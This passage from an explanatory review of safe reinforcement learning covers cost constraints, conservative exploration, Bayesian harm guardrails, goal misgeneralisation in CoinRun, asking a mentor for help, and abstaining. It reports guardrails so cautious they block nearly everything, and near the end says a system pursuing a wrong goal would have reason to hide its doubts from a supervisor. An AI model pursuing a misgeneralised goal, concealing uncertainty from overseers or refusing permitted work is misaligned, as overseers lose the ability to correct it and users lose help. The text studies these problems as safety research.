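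Jagerman and colleagues describe as a key assumption that the baseline's actions "can always be executed without risk". This is reasonable for a search engine, where a poor list of results wastes a few seconds of the user's time. In medicine or in a conversation about suicide, standard practice also harms some people, so comparing a new policy with it shows only that the new policy is no worse on average.

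### Why these methods need slack

The company could experiment only because its script did better than the rule required. The difference, 0.05 per customer, is the slack. If α were 0.01, the slack would be only 0.005 per customer, and the company would have to use the script with 99 customers, instead of the nine needed at α = 0.1, before it could try one action that might earn nothing. If α were zero, a learner that had only ever used the script could not try any action that might do worse than the script.

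Many guarantees for constrained decision processes also require slack, meaning that at least one policy keeps the average cost strictly below the limit. Mathematicians call the largest margin any policy can achieve *Slater's gap*, and the guarantees weaken as it shrinks.

The reason lies in λ, the price of cost. At the right price, no policy can beat the best permitted reward once it pays λ for each unit of cost above the limit and receives λ for each unit below. The safe policy receives λ × ξ, so

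safe policy's reward + λ × ξ ≤ best permitted reward,

and therefore

λ ≤ (best permitted reward − safe policy's reward) / ξ.

If the best permitted reward is 100 and the safe policy earns 60 while staying 4 below the cost limit, the penalty per unit of cost is at most 10. If the safe policy stays only 0.1 below the limit, the penalty could be as high as 400. An error of 0.05 in the estimated cost then changes a policy's score by 20 points instead of half a point, and the learner may swing between exceeding the limit and earning little reward.

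A small gap also takes more data to confirm. If the cost of a conversation typically varies by about 0.5 around its average, the company needs roughly 70 conversations to be 95 per cent sure that a policy is within the limit when the gap is 0.1, and nearly 7,000 when the gap is 0.01.

In practice, a system therefore needs slack to learn, but slack also allows it to do worse than it could. Somebody has to decide that customers may lose up to a tenth of the help they would otherwise have had. Where current practice is only just acceptable, as it may be for treating sepsis, there is no room for slack, even though improvement would be most welcome there.

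### Staying where return is possible

A designer can try to make sure that the system never gets stuck, instead of counting losses. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) does this by adding small random changes to the actions of a trusted baseline. The learner treats a state as unknown if it is further than a set distance from every state it remembers visiting, and then uses the baseline to return to familiar states. With no random changes, the learner never crashes but also never improves. Larger changes lead to more discoveries and more damage. The method relies on the baseline working in states that the learner has never seen.

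*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) requires that, after exploring, a system be able to get back to where it started by following some suitable policy. The paper calls this *ergodicity*, in a looser sense than Bartlett and Tewari's. Because the learner is unsure how the world works, the requirement is a probability. A designer might demand a 99 per cent chance of return, given the learner's current beliefs, and let it explore freely as long as it meets that demand. One test problem was a simulated rover on Martian terrain, where the rover may easily go down a steep slope that it can't climb back up.

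This requirement rules out the traps that ruin a learner in Heaven or Hell, but only those the learner has some reason to expect. If it wrongly believes that it can climb back up a slope, it will still go down. Even with a 99 per cent chance of returning from each trip, the learner has only about a 37 per cent chance of returning from all of 100 trips. Moldovan and Abbeel also proved that finding the best policy that meets the requirement is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can find it efficiently for large problems. Their practical algorithm searches a smaller set of policies that are certain to meet the requirement, so it may miss better ones.

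Being able to return to an earlier state is also an imperfect proxy for safety. A rover that drives over a colleague's instrument and then comes back still meets the requirement, unless the designers included the instrument in the state. Including more in the state makes the requirement stricter, until it may forbid everything. For example, if the state includes what a customer has read, every reply an assistant sends is irreversible, because the customer can't unread it. The designer has to decide which changes matter, and that takes much the same knowledge as deciding which actions are harmful.

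### Growing a set of safe actions

A learner can also start from one action known to be safe and work outwards. Suppose engineers want to find the best setting for a machine, which is safe as long as its safety margin is not below 0. They know that the margin is 3 at setting 0 and changes by at most 1 for each unit of the setting.

1. At setting 0 the margin is 3, so every setting up to 3 must be safe.
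2. The learner tries setting 3 and measures a margin of 2. Every setting up to 5 must then be safe.
3. It tries setting 5 and measures a margin of 1, which extends the safe range to 6.

The learner repeats this until the range stops growing, then uses the best setting it has found. Real measurements contain errors, so practical algorithms use the lowest plausible margin at each setting and guarantee safety only with high probability.

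The procedure depends on knowing how fast the margin can change. If it could fall by 2 per unit, only settings up to 1.5 would have been certain to be safe at the start, and the learner's first trial at setting 3 might have had a margin of −3. The learner also cannot skip over dangerous settings, so if those from 7 to 8 are dangerous and the best setting is 10, it will never reach 10.

In *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts*, Baumann and Schön (2024) extended SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm of this kind, to work when a machine's current operating conditions are unknown. They used a pendulum that had to balance while people added different weights to it, and only a camera showed which weight was attached. When the weight is too uncertain from the image, the algorithm runs a safe policy for a while and compares the pendulum's movements with earlier recordings to identify it.

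That first policy has to be safe whatever the weight, since the learner cannot yet tell which one is on. Baumann and Schön accept that this may seem a strong assumption, but point out that the policy can perform arbitrarily badly as long as it is safe. Their example is a mobile robot that barely moves. Such a policy probably exists on a laboratory bench or in an empty warehouse. It may not exist outside such limited domains, and the method cannot start without one.

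### Bounding the chance of harm in each situation

All the methods so far need either a model of the dangers or a safe starting point. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) makes the weaker assumption that the correct theory of how the world works is on a list of candidates, without anyone having to know which one it is. Its guardrail estimates the chance of harm from each proposed action in the current situation, rather than averaging over situations.

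As data arrive, the system updates the probability of each theory using Bayes' rule. It then ranks the theories from most to least likely and keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction β of the combined probability of that theory and all likelier ones. It blocks an action if the chance of harm under any of the theories it keeps is above a set limit.

Suppose the assistant is considering whether to tell the customer to push the cable aside, and has three theories.

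| Theory | Probability now | Chance of harm from pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone line | 0.70 | 0.001 |
| Power line, switched off | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Live power line | 0.05 | 0.6 |

The average chance of harm over the theories is about 3.6 per cent, so a limit of 5 per cent would allow the advice. If β is 0.03, the system keeps all three theories, because even the least likely has more than 3 per cent of the total. The highest predicted chance of harm is then 60 per cent, so the system blocks the advice. If β is 0.1, the system drops the theory of the live power line. The highest remaining prediction is 2 per cent, so the system gives the advice.

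Bengio and colleagues prove how small β has to be. Let δ (delta) be the chance of failure that the designer will accept. If β is less than δ times the true theory's initial probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm in any situation never exceeds the highest estimate among the theories the system keeps. If three theories start out equally likely and δ is 0.1, β must be below 0.033.

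The true theory must therefore be on the list with a starting probability above zero. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft post, argues that checking this amounts to checking that the system's picture of the world is adequate, which was the original safety problem. That seems right for open conversation. In a narrow domain, however, engineers may well be able to justify a list of every plausible theory, just as they can sometimes justify the model a shield relies on.

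A long list of theories also causes problems, because it makes each theory's starting probability small. Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated 10-armed slot machine that explodes if a reward is too high. There were 1,024 equally likely ways the rewards could work, so a δ of 0.05 would require a β below about 0.00005. With β close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, and the learner rarely died but earned little. The guardrail rejected few actions when β was close to 1, and the learner often died. The paper lists limiting this overcaution as an unsolved problem.

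A system with a limit on the risk of each action also needs a limit on how many risky actions it may take. If each action has a 10 per cent chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in a full game of 25 rounds is about 93 per cent.

The guardrail also doesn't determine what the system does after it blocks an action. In the experiment, if the guardrail rejected all 10 arms, the game ended and no further harm could occur. In a conversation about a live cable, harm can still occur after a block. Under a cautious enough theory, silence, a refusal and a transfer to a busy engineer might all exceed the limit. The designer could have the system take the action with the lowest bound, but this is only an upper bound on the risk, so that action may not be the safest.

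The table sets out what each method has to know and how it typically goes wrong.

| Method | What somebody must know beforehand | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained decision process | A cost for every kind of harm, and that some policy stays below the limit with room to spare | Rare disasters fit within the average |
| Action replacement | A model that covers every relevant danger, a verified starting state and a safe substitute | The model is wrong, and no verified action is left |
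| Conservative exploration | What the baseline earns, and that its worst results are acceptable | The total holds up while individuals suffer |
| Keeping a way back | Which changes matter, and how likely return is | The system does harm on a trip it returns from |
| Growing a safe set | One safe starting policy, and how fast safety can change | Safety changes faster than expected |
| Bounding harm in each situation | A list of theories that includes the true one | The system blocks nearly everything and has no safe action left |

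## Recognising an unfamiliar situation and asking for help

A guardrail at its most cautious blocks every action, even when an engineer standing in the customer's drive could see at once which action is safe. A system with little information about the dangers can ask someone who knows more. But it has to recognise that it doesn't understand its situation, and the person has to answer before any harm occurs.

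### Doubts that training data cannot settle

If a coffee-making robot trained on clear surfaces encounters a vase, it cannot work out whether breaking the vase matters, but anyone in the kitchen could tell the robot. Plaut therefore wants systems to request supervision when they are uncertain, so that nobody has to watch every action. One person could then supervise many systems, if the systems can recognise when to ask.

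The robot faces a new object, but a system can also misunderstand its task without meeting one, if two different goals called for the same behaviour throughout training. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not in use, and pursues it competently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes this from goal misspecification, where the goal people give the system is itself a poor stand-in for what they want. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that, in general, training that is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially different one may produce an agent that pursues the other goal in new situations.

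The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game where an agent runs and jumps from left to right past enemies and gaps. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the agent received a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level in training, and Plaut reports that such an agent learns to collect it about 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the enemies skilfully but often missed the coin and ran on to the right-hand end. In every training level, going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin.

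More varied training removes this particular ambiguity. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could collect them anywhere in the level. But a designer has to suspect the problem before varying the coin's position. *CoinRun* (2023) reports an agent that learned to collect the misplaced coin without any new rewards, by continuing to learn in the new levels. The agent can learn from those levels that the coin and the wall are separate, but not which one the designers wanted. The method presumably depends on built-in assumptions about goals that happened to be right for this game.

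### Rules for when to ask

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh and colleagues let the CoinRun agent ask a mentor for help. Asking consistently improved its results, but when the decision to ask was based on the agent's internal state, the agent tended to ask only after it had made a mistake. The researchers examined that internal state and found signs that it did not represent the coin. In training, the agent collected the coin anyway when it ran to the wall, so it had no need to keep track of the coin and could hardly become unsure about it.

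Plaut describes a later study by Czempin and colleagues (2026) in which the mentor kept control for the rest of the level once the agent asked for help. The researchers chose this design because they were most interested in high-stakes uses, where a mentor should take over whenever there is substantial doubt. They compared several rules for when to ask with one that asked at random at the start of each level, accounting for how often each rule asked.

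| When the agent asks | Compared with asking at random at the start |
|---|---|
| With a fixed probability at every step | Better |
| When its most likely action has a low probability | Better |
| When several trained networks disagree | No better |
| When the image or the agent's internal state looks unlike those in training | No better |

The first rule detects nothing, but it still directs help to the levels where the agent gets stuck. Suppose the agent has a 1 per cent chance of asking for help at each step. It asks in about 40 per cent of levels where it finds the coin within 50 steps, and in more than 99 per cent of levels where it misses the coin and stays at the wall for 500 steps.

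Plaut points out that this works only because going to the wall does no harm. If the wall killed the agent, many of its requests would come too late, as they would if the electricity company's assistant asked an engineer only after giving ten minutes of bad advice about a cable. The success of the second rule is also uncertain, since asking at random did better in the earlier experiments, where the agent got control back after help. Plaut describes all the methods as moderately successful at best.

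The more elaborate detectors come from research on larger differences, such as a new kind of image. Plaut suspects that they fail because moving a small yellow coin changes very little of the picture. He knows of no demonstration of goal misgeneralisation outside video games, so nobody yet knows how well any of these rules would work on a language model with the same fault.

CoinRun is also only one game. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a set of tests covering several kinds of task. The agent has to learn when to hand over to an expert without interacting with that expert during training. This is realistic because few companies could keep an expert on hand throughout training. But the experts in these tests are simulated, so they are never busy or tired.

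### What a language model's confidence is worth

A language model produces a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) tested whether these probabilities indicate when a model is likely to be wrong in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*. They gave 14 chat models multiple-choice questions from five collections and recorded the probability of the letter each model chose. According to Plaut's research agenda, the project eventually covered 15 models.

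A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90 per cent of the answers it gives with 90 per cent confidence are correct. A company could limit a calibrated model's errors to 5 per cent of its answers by having it answer only when its confidence is above 95 per cent. But the chat models were consistently overconfident, and those that answered more questions correctly were no better calibrated. Earlier research had found that models were well calibrated before chat training, so this training seems to worsen calibration.

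The probabilities were still useful for ranking answers. A model that is 90 per cent confident whenever it is right and 80 per cent confident whenever it is wrong may be badly calibrated, but a threshold of 85 per cent separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The study measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random probabilities would score 50 per cent. More accurate models generally scored higher. Falcon 7B, the weakest model, scored 52 per cent, while GPT-4 Turbo, the most accurate, scored 86 per cent.

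A company therefore has to find the threshold by testing. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 2. If p is the chance of being right, the model should answer when p − 2(1 − p) is above 0, or when p is above two-thirds. A calibrated model could use two-thirds as its threshold, but the right threshold for a chat model might be 90 per cent, and somebody has to check its answers to find out. In the study, 20 questions with known answers were enough to choose a threshold that improved scores substantially.

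All of these models are now old. Multiple-choice questions also have only one right letter, whereas a written reply can give the same advice in different words. A reply about a cable could begin "Stay away" or "Keep clear". If the model gives "Stay" and "Keep" a 50 per cent chance each, its highest probability is only 50 per cent, even though both replies give the same advice. A single probability can therefore combine uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording.

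### What false alarms cost

A detector of rare dangers raises mostly false alarms, as the earlier example of suicide risk showed, and these false alarms can do more harm than the detector prevents. Suppose that 100 of the company's next 100,000 conversations need a fallback, and that a detector correctly classifies 95 per cent of those 100 and 95 per cent of the rest.

- Of the 100 that need a fallback, it catches 95 and misses 5.
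- Of the 99,900 that do not, it flags 4,995.

Fewer than 2 per cent of the alarms are real. Whether the detector does any good depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose the assistant ends the conversation. This prevents 40 units of harm to a person who needed it to end, but causes 1 unit of harm to anyone else, because they lose the help they came for. The detector then prevents 95 × 40, or 3,800, units of harm and causes 4,995, so the company would do less harm without it.

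If the assistant instead adds a warning and stays in the conversation, it might prevent only 20 units of harm per real case but cause 0.1 units for each of the other users. In total, it would prevent 1,900 units of harm and cause about 500.

The company could also run a second check on the flagged conversations. If that check is also right 95 per cent of the time, and makes its mistakes independently of the first, about 90 real cases and 250 false alarms remain. More than a quarter of the remaining alarms are real, but the two checks together miss about 10 people instead of 5. It is doubtful that the mistakes would be independent, because two detectors trained on the same conversations will probably misjudge many of the same messages.

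As with the classifier that checks replies, the 95 per cent figure comes from past examples, and an unfamiliar situation is by definition unlike most of them.

### Pessimism with a mentor

Theoretical work on asking for help largely assumes that a learner can already detect unfamiliar situations, and studies what it could then achieve. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent with no separate detector. The agent assumes the worst about actions it does not understand, and asks a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do better.

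Like Bengio and colleagues' guardrail, the agent works from a list of theories with a probability for each. It selects theories, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those theories. A β closer to 1 makes this agent more cautious but the guardrail less cautious.

Suppose the assistant has the same three theories about the cable as before, and scores each piece of advice from 0 to 1.

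| Theory | Probability | Value of "push it aside" | Value of "stay away" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone line | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Power line, switched off | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Live power line | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

If β is 0.9, the assistant needs to consider only the first two theories. The worst value of "push it aside" is then 0.85, so the assistant gives that advice. If β is 0.96, it must also consider the theory with the live power line. The worst value then falls to 0.10, so the assistant tells the customer to stay away.

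To decide whether to ask for help, the agent picks one theory of the world and one theory of how the mentor behaves, each at random according to its probability. It then calculates the value the mentor would achieve if both were true. The agent asks for help if that value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. Suppose the mentor would achieve 0.8. With β at 0.9, the agent's worst-case value from acting alone is 0.85, so it does not ask. With β at 0.96, its worst-case value is only 0.6, so it asks whenever the random amount is below 0.2. Pessimism therefore makes the agent ask for help more often, as well as act more carefully.

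Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, and that its chance of asking the mentor for help falls towards zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event of a given kind unless the mentor has already caused one. The designers do not have to define the bad event, but they have to limit how much computation it would take to recognise one. The guarantee covers only actions that cause the event immediately. An action that leads to the event later counts as a different event, which may be harder to recognise.

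As with the guardrail, the true theory has to be on the list, and a list broad enough to make that a safe assumption is far too long for any computer to work through. In an Alignment Forum post with the same title, Cohen (michaelcohen, 2020) adds that it is unclear how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to trust. A more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts acting alone. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah notes that such an agent may always defer to the mentor, which would make it useless.

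In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proves a limit on regret in a world that has traps and never resets. Her learner uses posterior sampling, which picks a theory at random, weighted by probability, and plans as if it were true. A separate procedure decides which actions are too risky to take alone and leaves them to an adviser. According to Plaut and colleagues, the learner can eventually do better than the adviser if the adviser takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. But Kosoy's proof covers only finite numbers of theories, states and actions. Her limit on regret also grows in proportion to the number of states, which is a problem in conversations, where the same state almost never occurs twice.

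### Why the payoffs are multiplied

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues do not use the list of theories. In each round, the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet.

Adding up payoffs hides small risks, as it did with the dangerous reply about wiring. If each of 10,000 replies has a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, the payoffs add up to 9,990 out of a possible 10,000. But the chance of getting through all 10,000 rounds without a catastrophe is their product,

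0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045,

or about 1 in 22,000. The multiplication is valid even if the risks are related, because each payoff already assumes that no catastrophe has happened before.

Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all the rounds minus the learner's. Plaut and colleagues want regret to shrink towards zero as the number of rounds grows. It is not enough for the average regret per round to shrink, since the learner above adds only 0.1 percentage points of risk in each round but is still almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

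The learner never sees the payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers.

### Why a learner may have to ask constantly

Their Theorem 4.1 shows that a mentor is not enough in general. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds, then in the worst case the learner's regret approaches 1. The learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor would certainly have avoided one. The proof builds a world with no pattern to learn:

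1. Each situation is a point on a line, divided into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe. The other carries a small risk, highest in the middle of the section and zero at its edges.
2. Which action is safe varies from one section to the next without any pattern, so an answer about one section reveals nothing about the others.
3. If the learner asks far fewer questions than there are sections, it has to guess in most of them, and about half of its guesses are wrong.
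4. If there are also far fewer sections than rounds, the small risks accumulate until catastrophe is almost certain.

Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, and the learner asks 1,000 questions. At least 9,000 sections remain unknown, so it guesses wrong about 450,000 times. If payoffs change by at most 1 over the length of the line, a wrong guess can carry an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. The learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 1 in 77,000.

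The learner could avoid failure by asking at least once in every section, which takes about 10,000 well-placed questions. But the theorem concerns the worst case, and for any fixed plan that asks more and more rarely, some world has enough sections to make the plan fail.

### What lets the learner stop asking

Plaut and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. They require the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that a learner could master if no mistake were catastrophic. One measure of such a class is its *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which every possible combination of answers is given by some policy in the class. Suppose the engineer always says "stay away" if a cable hangs below some height that the learner does not know. The VC dimension is 1, because no such rule says "stay away" for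 the higher of two cables but not the lower. In the world with 10,000 unrelated sections, the VC dimension is 10,000, and under the theorem it can grow without limit.

If we rely on a finite VC dimension, the situations must also be somewhat spread out, so that nobody can keep choosing the exact points where the learner is most likely to err. This condition is unnecessary if a stricter measure, the *Littlestone dimension*, is finite. But the Littlestone dimension is infinite even for the rule about cable height if the height can take any value.

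The algorithm then works as follows:

1. The learner gives a weight to each policy the mentor might be following, and picks one at random in proportion to the weights.
2. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor anyway, and lowers the weights of policies that would have answered differently.
3. It also asks if the current situation is too far from every earlier one where the mentor took the action that the chosen policy proposes.
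4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.

The random questions limit how many mistakes the learner makes. The distance check limits how bad each mistake can be, provided that similar situations call for similar actions. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption *local generalisation*. If the mentor took some action in situation x′, then taking it in situation x satisfies

payoff of the mentor's action for x − payoff of the action from x′ ≤ L × distance between x and x′,

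where L is a fixed number that the learner does not have to know.

Under these assumptions, the regret approaches zero and the learner asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds. The speed depends heavily on n, the number of measurements that describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the upper bound on the number of questions in T rounds grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), and the upper bound on regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)). For a million rounds, these formulas give 100,000 questions and 1 percentage point of extra risk when n = 1, and about 720,000 questions and 52 percentage points when n = 10.

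These are upper limits, and the algorithm may do better in practice. But a language model typically represents a message with thousands of numbers, so the result proves that asking can work in principle but is little help in estimating how many engineers the company would need. Plaut says that a later version of the algorithm, which also earns reward, is not meant for practical use either.

### Earning reward without resets

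A learner could avoid catastrophe and still be useless, so *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* adds the aim of earning reward. The learner acts in a world where actions can have permanent effects and nobody resets it. The mentor lets the learner avoid the Heaven or Hell problem by showing it which action to take before it has tried either.

Plaut and colleagues prove that total regret and the total number of questions can both grow more slowly than time. For example, if regret grows in proportion to T^(3/4), it is about 32,000 after a million rounds and a million after 100 million rounds, so the average falls from about 0.03 per round to 0.01. Regret here compares the learner with the mentor when both start from the same state and then act separately, so it includes all the reward the learner loses if it falls into a trap.

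The proof shows that an algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in general also earns high reward. Avoiding only one known kind of catastrophe would not be enough, since a parked car avoids crashes and goes nowhere. The guarantee in the earlier paper holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation, and the learner never sees which one applies. Roughly speaking, it cannot tell which of the mentor's habits are for safety, so it has to follow nearly all of them, including those that only earn reward. It then reaches states about as good as the mentor's and acts about as well in them.

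### When similar situations are not alike

All this depends on judging how similar two situations are. Plaut gives the example of spots on an X-ray. A spot of 3 millimetres and one of 3.1 millimetres usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, a learner that compared only sizes would wrongly apply what it knew about one spot to the other. A better description of the spots would show that they are very different, but someone has to find that description, or a detector has to behave as if it had found it.

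The electricity company has this problem with almost every message about a cable. "There's a black wire across my drive" could describe a dead telephone line or a live power line, and the distance between two identical messages is zero. If the engineer once told a customer to move a wire that turned out to be harmless, the assistant may treat the next such message as familiar and give the same advice without asking the engineer. The state has to include whatever the engineer used to tell the two kinds of wire apart.

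Plaut accepts that perfect measurements of distance are unrealistic. The CoinRun experiments suggest that the problem is serious, because established detectors failed to detect a change that completely altered the right action. Under the theory, an agent should ask for help when the situation is unfamiliar, but nobody yet has a dependable way to make language models and game-playing agents do this.

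Regret compares the learner with its mentor, so a learner with no regret is still as likely to cause a catastrophe as the mentor is. Plaut and colleagues think that a high-stakes system should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better not to build the system if no such mentor exists.

A system also has to be willing to ask. If it already pursued the wrong goal and expected a supervisor to stop it, it would have a reason to hide its doubts. Plaut agrees that his approach would not catch such a system after release. He wants to use the approach during training, so that the system remains unsure of its true objective and benefits from asking. This is reasonable for a system still learning its goal, but it offers little protection once the system has settled on a bad one.

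### The cost of supervision

Instead of waiting for an agent to ask for help, a person can watch it and step in. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders and colleagues had a person block an agent's disastrous actions as it learned to play Atari video games. A second system learned to imitate the person's decisions and then took over the watching. This prevented every disaster only where the disasters were simple to recognise, although a later paper, *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018), credits the approach with training agents "without a single catastrophe". When the disasters were more complicated, the method only reduced their number. Saunders and colleagues concluded that harder environments would need an infeasible amount of human labour.

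If a person needs two seconds to check each action, checking a million actions takes about 556 hours, or 14 working weeks. If one action in 10,000 is dangerous, the person will have seen only about 100 dangerous actions, which may be too few to train an automated replacement.

Cohen and Hutter also point out that a mentor who would never accidentally cause a disaster when acting alone may still fail to recognise that someone else's actions are leading to one. For example, an engineer who always keeps away from downed cables may approve an unusual plan for moving one because each step looks harmless. Asking the engineer what to do is therefore safer than asking whether the assistant's plan is all right.

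Having the system ask for help reduces the work people must do but does not eliminate it. In the theory, the number of questions falls because the learner remembers the answers. The CoinRun agents did not learn from one level to the next, so they would have kept asking at the same rate. A company that wants its assistant to need less help over time has to let it learn from the engineers' answers, and then has to check what it has learned.

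### Choosing which cases to pass to a doctor

In medicine, a system can be trained to decide whether to diagnose a scan itself or pass it to a doctor. Researchers call this training *learning to defer*. The obvious rule, which sends the doctor the scans the system is least confident about, doesn't account for whether the doctor would do any better.

Suppose a hospital has 100 blurred scans and 100 scans of a rare disease, and a doctor has time for only 100.

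| | System correct | Doctor correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100 blurred scans | 70 | 65 |
| 100 scans of the rare disease | 80 | 95 |

If the system's confidence matches its accuracy, it passes the blurred scans to the doctor. Together they then make 65 + 80 = 145 correct diagnoses, fewer than the 150 the system would make alone. If it instead passes on the scans of the rare disease, they make 70 + 95 = 165. A good rule therefore has to predict the doctor's mistakes as well as the system's, which requires records of doctors' diagnoses and what later turned out to be true.

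A rule learned in one hospital may not work in another. Plaut cites a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues in which networks trained to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from elsewhere. The doctors will differ too. If the second hospital's only specialist in the rare disease is on leave, passing those scans to a doctor may not help, and the rule can't account for the absence unless someone supplies that information.

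### While help is on its way

In both of the papers on asking for help by Plaut and colleagues, the mentor answers immediately, before the learner has to act, so the guarantees do not cover what happens while the learner waits. In practice, the wait comes when the system has judged that it does not know what to do.

Suppose a customer who is in the drive without advice has a 2 per cent chance of touching the cable each minute. Over a ten-minute wait, the chance is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 per cent. If the assistant's first message tells the customer to go indoors and this cuts the risk to 0.2 per cent a minute, the chance over the same wait falls to about 2 per cent.

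Waits also grow when many people need help at once. Suppose ten engineers each spend ten minutes on a call, so together they can take 60 calls an hour. In an ordinary month, the detector that is right 95 per cent of the time sends them 5,090 of 100,000 conversations, or about 7 an hour, which they can easily handle. After a storm, the same 100,000 conversations might arrive in one day, with 10,000 of them about damaged cables. The detector then catches 9,500 of these and raises 4,500 false alarms, which comes to about 580 calls an hour. Someone who joins the queue at the end of the first hour would wait more than eight hours. For most of that night, the assistant has to act as if it had no mentor.

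## Abstaining or quitting when no help is available

Until an engineer is free, the assistant can either answer from its training or decline. Liaw and Plaut study whether a system in this position can learn which to do without asking anyone or making a ruinous mistake. They leave out the mentor because there may be too few people to supervise every system, and because a system may have to behave safely for some time before help arrives.

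### Learning where to trust the task policy

In this model, committing to the task policy gives a reward of at most 1, with no limit on the possible loss, while abstaining always gives 0 and the system learns nothing from it.

Each input is a list of n numbers, and the system can measure its distance from the familiar point that represents the training data. It knows L, the most that the reward for committing can change per unit of distance, as well as the amount of random noise in the rewards and the number of rounds, T. It then proceeds as follows:

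1. It sets a trusted region around the familiar point, with a radius equal to the natural logarithm of T. For 10,000 conversations, the radius is about 9.2.
2. It divides the region into equal cells. If a single number describes each message, 10,000 conversations call for about 400 cells.
3. It abstains on every input outside the region.
4. For an input inside the region, it takes the average reward from earlier commits in the same cell, then adds a margin for chance and for differences within the cell. If the sum is below 0, it abstains. Otherwise it commits and updates the average.

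The margin is infinite in a cell the system has never tried, so it always commits there. The algorithm is cautious about inputs outside the region and, much like an ordinary bandit algorithm, optimistic about those inside. Once it abstains in a cell, it gets no more data from that cell, so it abstains there for good.

Suppose rewards in a cell vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1, and the observed average matches the true one. With the usual constant in the formula for the margin, the system gives up on a cell after about 4 commits if the average is −5, and after about 83 if it is −1. In the milder case, about 83 customers receive advice that does more harm than good on average before the assistant stops giving it.

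The size of the region determines how bad a single mistake can be. If L is 1, a commit inside the region can lose a little over 9 when T is 10,000. If the company plans a million conversations, the radius and the worst possible loss both grow to roughly 13.8, because the system has more rounds to make up for the loss. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that, in their model, any error stops being catastrophic if T is large enough. This makes sense for money, but expecting to serve more customers does not make a customer's death repairable.

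### When every input is unfamiliar

The algorithm can learn only if some inputs fall inside the trusted region. Liaw and Plaut's Theorem 4.2 covers the opposite case, where every input lies at distance T from the familiar point. The theorem says that no algorithm can then guarantee that regret grows more slowly than T. The proof compares two worlds:

- In one, the task policy works everywhere, and committing always earns 1. A system that never commits loses T in total.
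- In the other, the reward for committing falls by L with each unit of distance, so a commit earns 1 − LT. A system that commits even once loses at least LT − 1.

The system cannot tell the worlds apart until it commits. If the worlds are equally likely, L is 1, and T is 10,000, the expected regret is at least about 5,000 whatever the system does. The distance has to grow with T because the loss from a mistake of any fixed size becomes negligible relative to T if the system runs for long enough.

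This resembles the Heaven or Hell problem, except that the system can stay safe by abstaining every time, which gives a total reward of 0. Liaw and Plaut recommend this, but a system that always abstains never learns whether the task policy would have worked.

### What the guarantee means for 10,000 conversations

If each input comes independently from the same fixed distribution, Liaw and Plaut prove that the algorithm's expected regret grows no faster than

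(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T),

where σ² measures the noise in the rewards and P is the probability that an input falls outside the trusted region. The first term is the cost of learning inside the region. The second is the cost of abstaining outside it, where the task policy might have done well. Both terms grow more slowly than T.

The first term depends heavily on how many numbers describe an input. Without the constants and logarithms, its value for 10,000 rounds is:

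- 10,000^(2/3), or about 464, for one number;
- 10,000^(11/12), or about 4,640, for ten numbers;
- 10,000^(1001/1002), or about 9,910, for a thousand numbers.

A system that always abstains loses at most 10,000 over the same period, because committing never earns more than 1. With a thousand numbers, learning therefore gains almost nothing by this measure.

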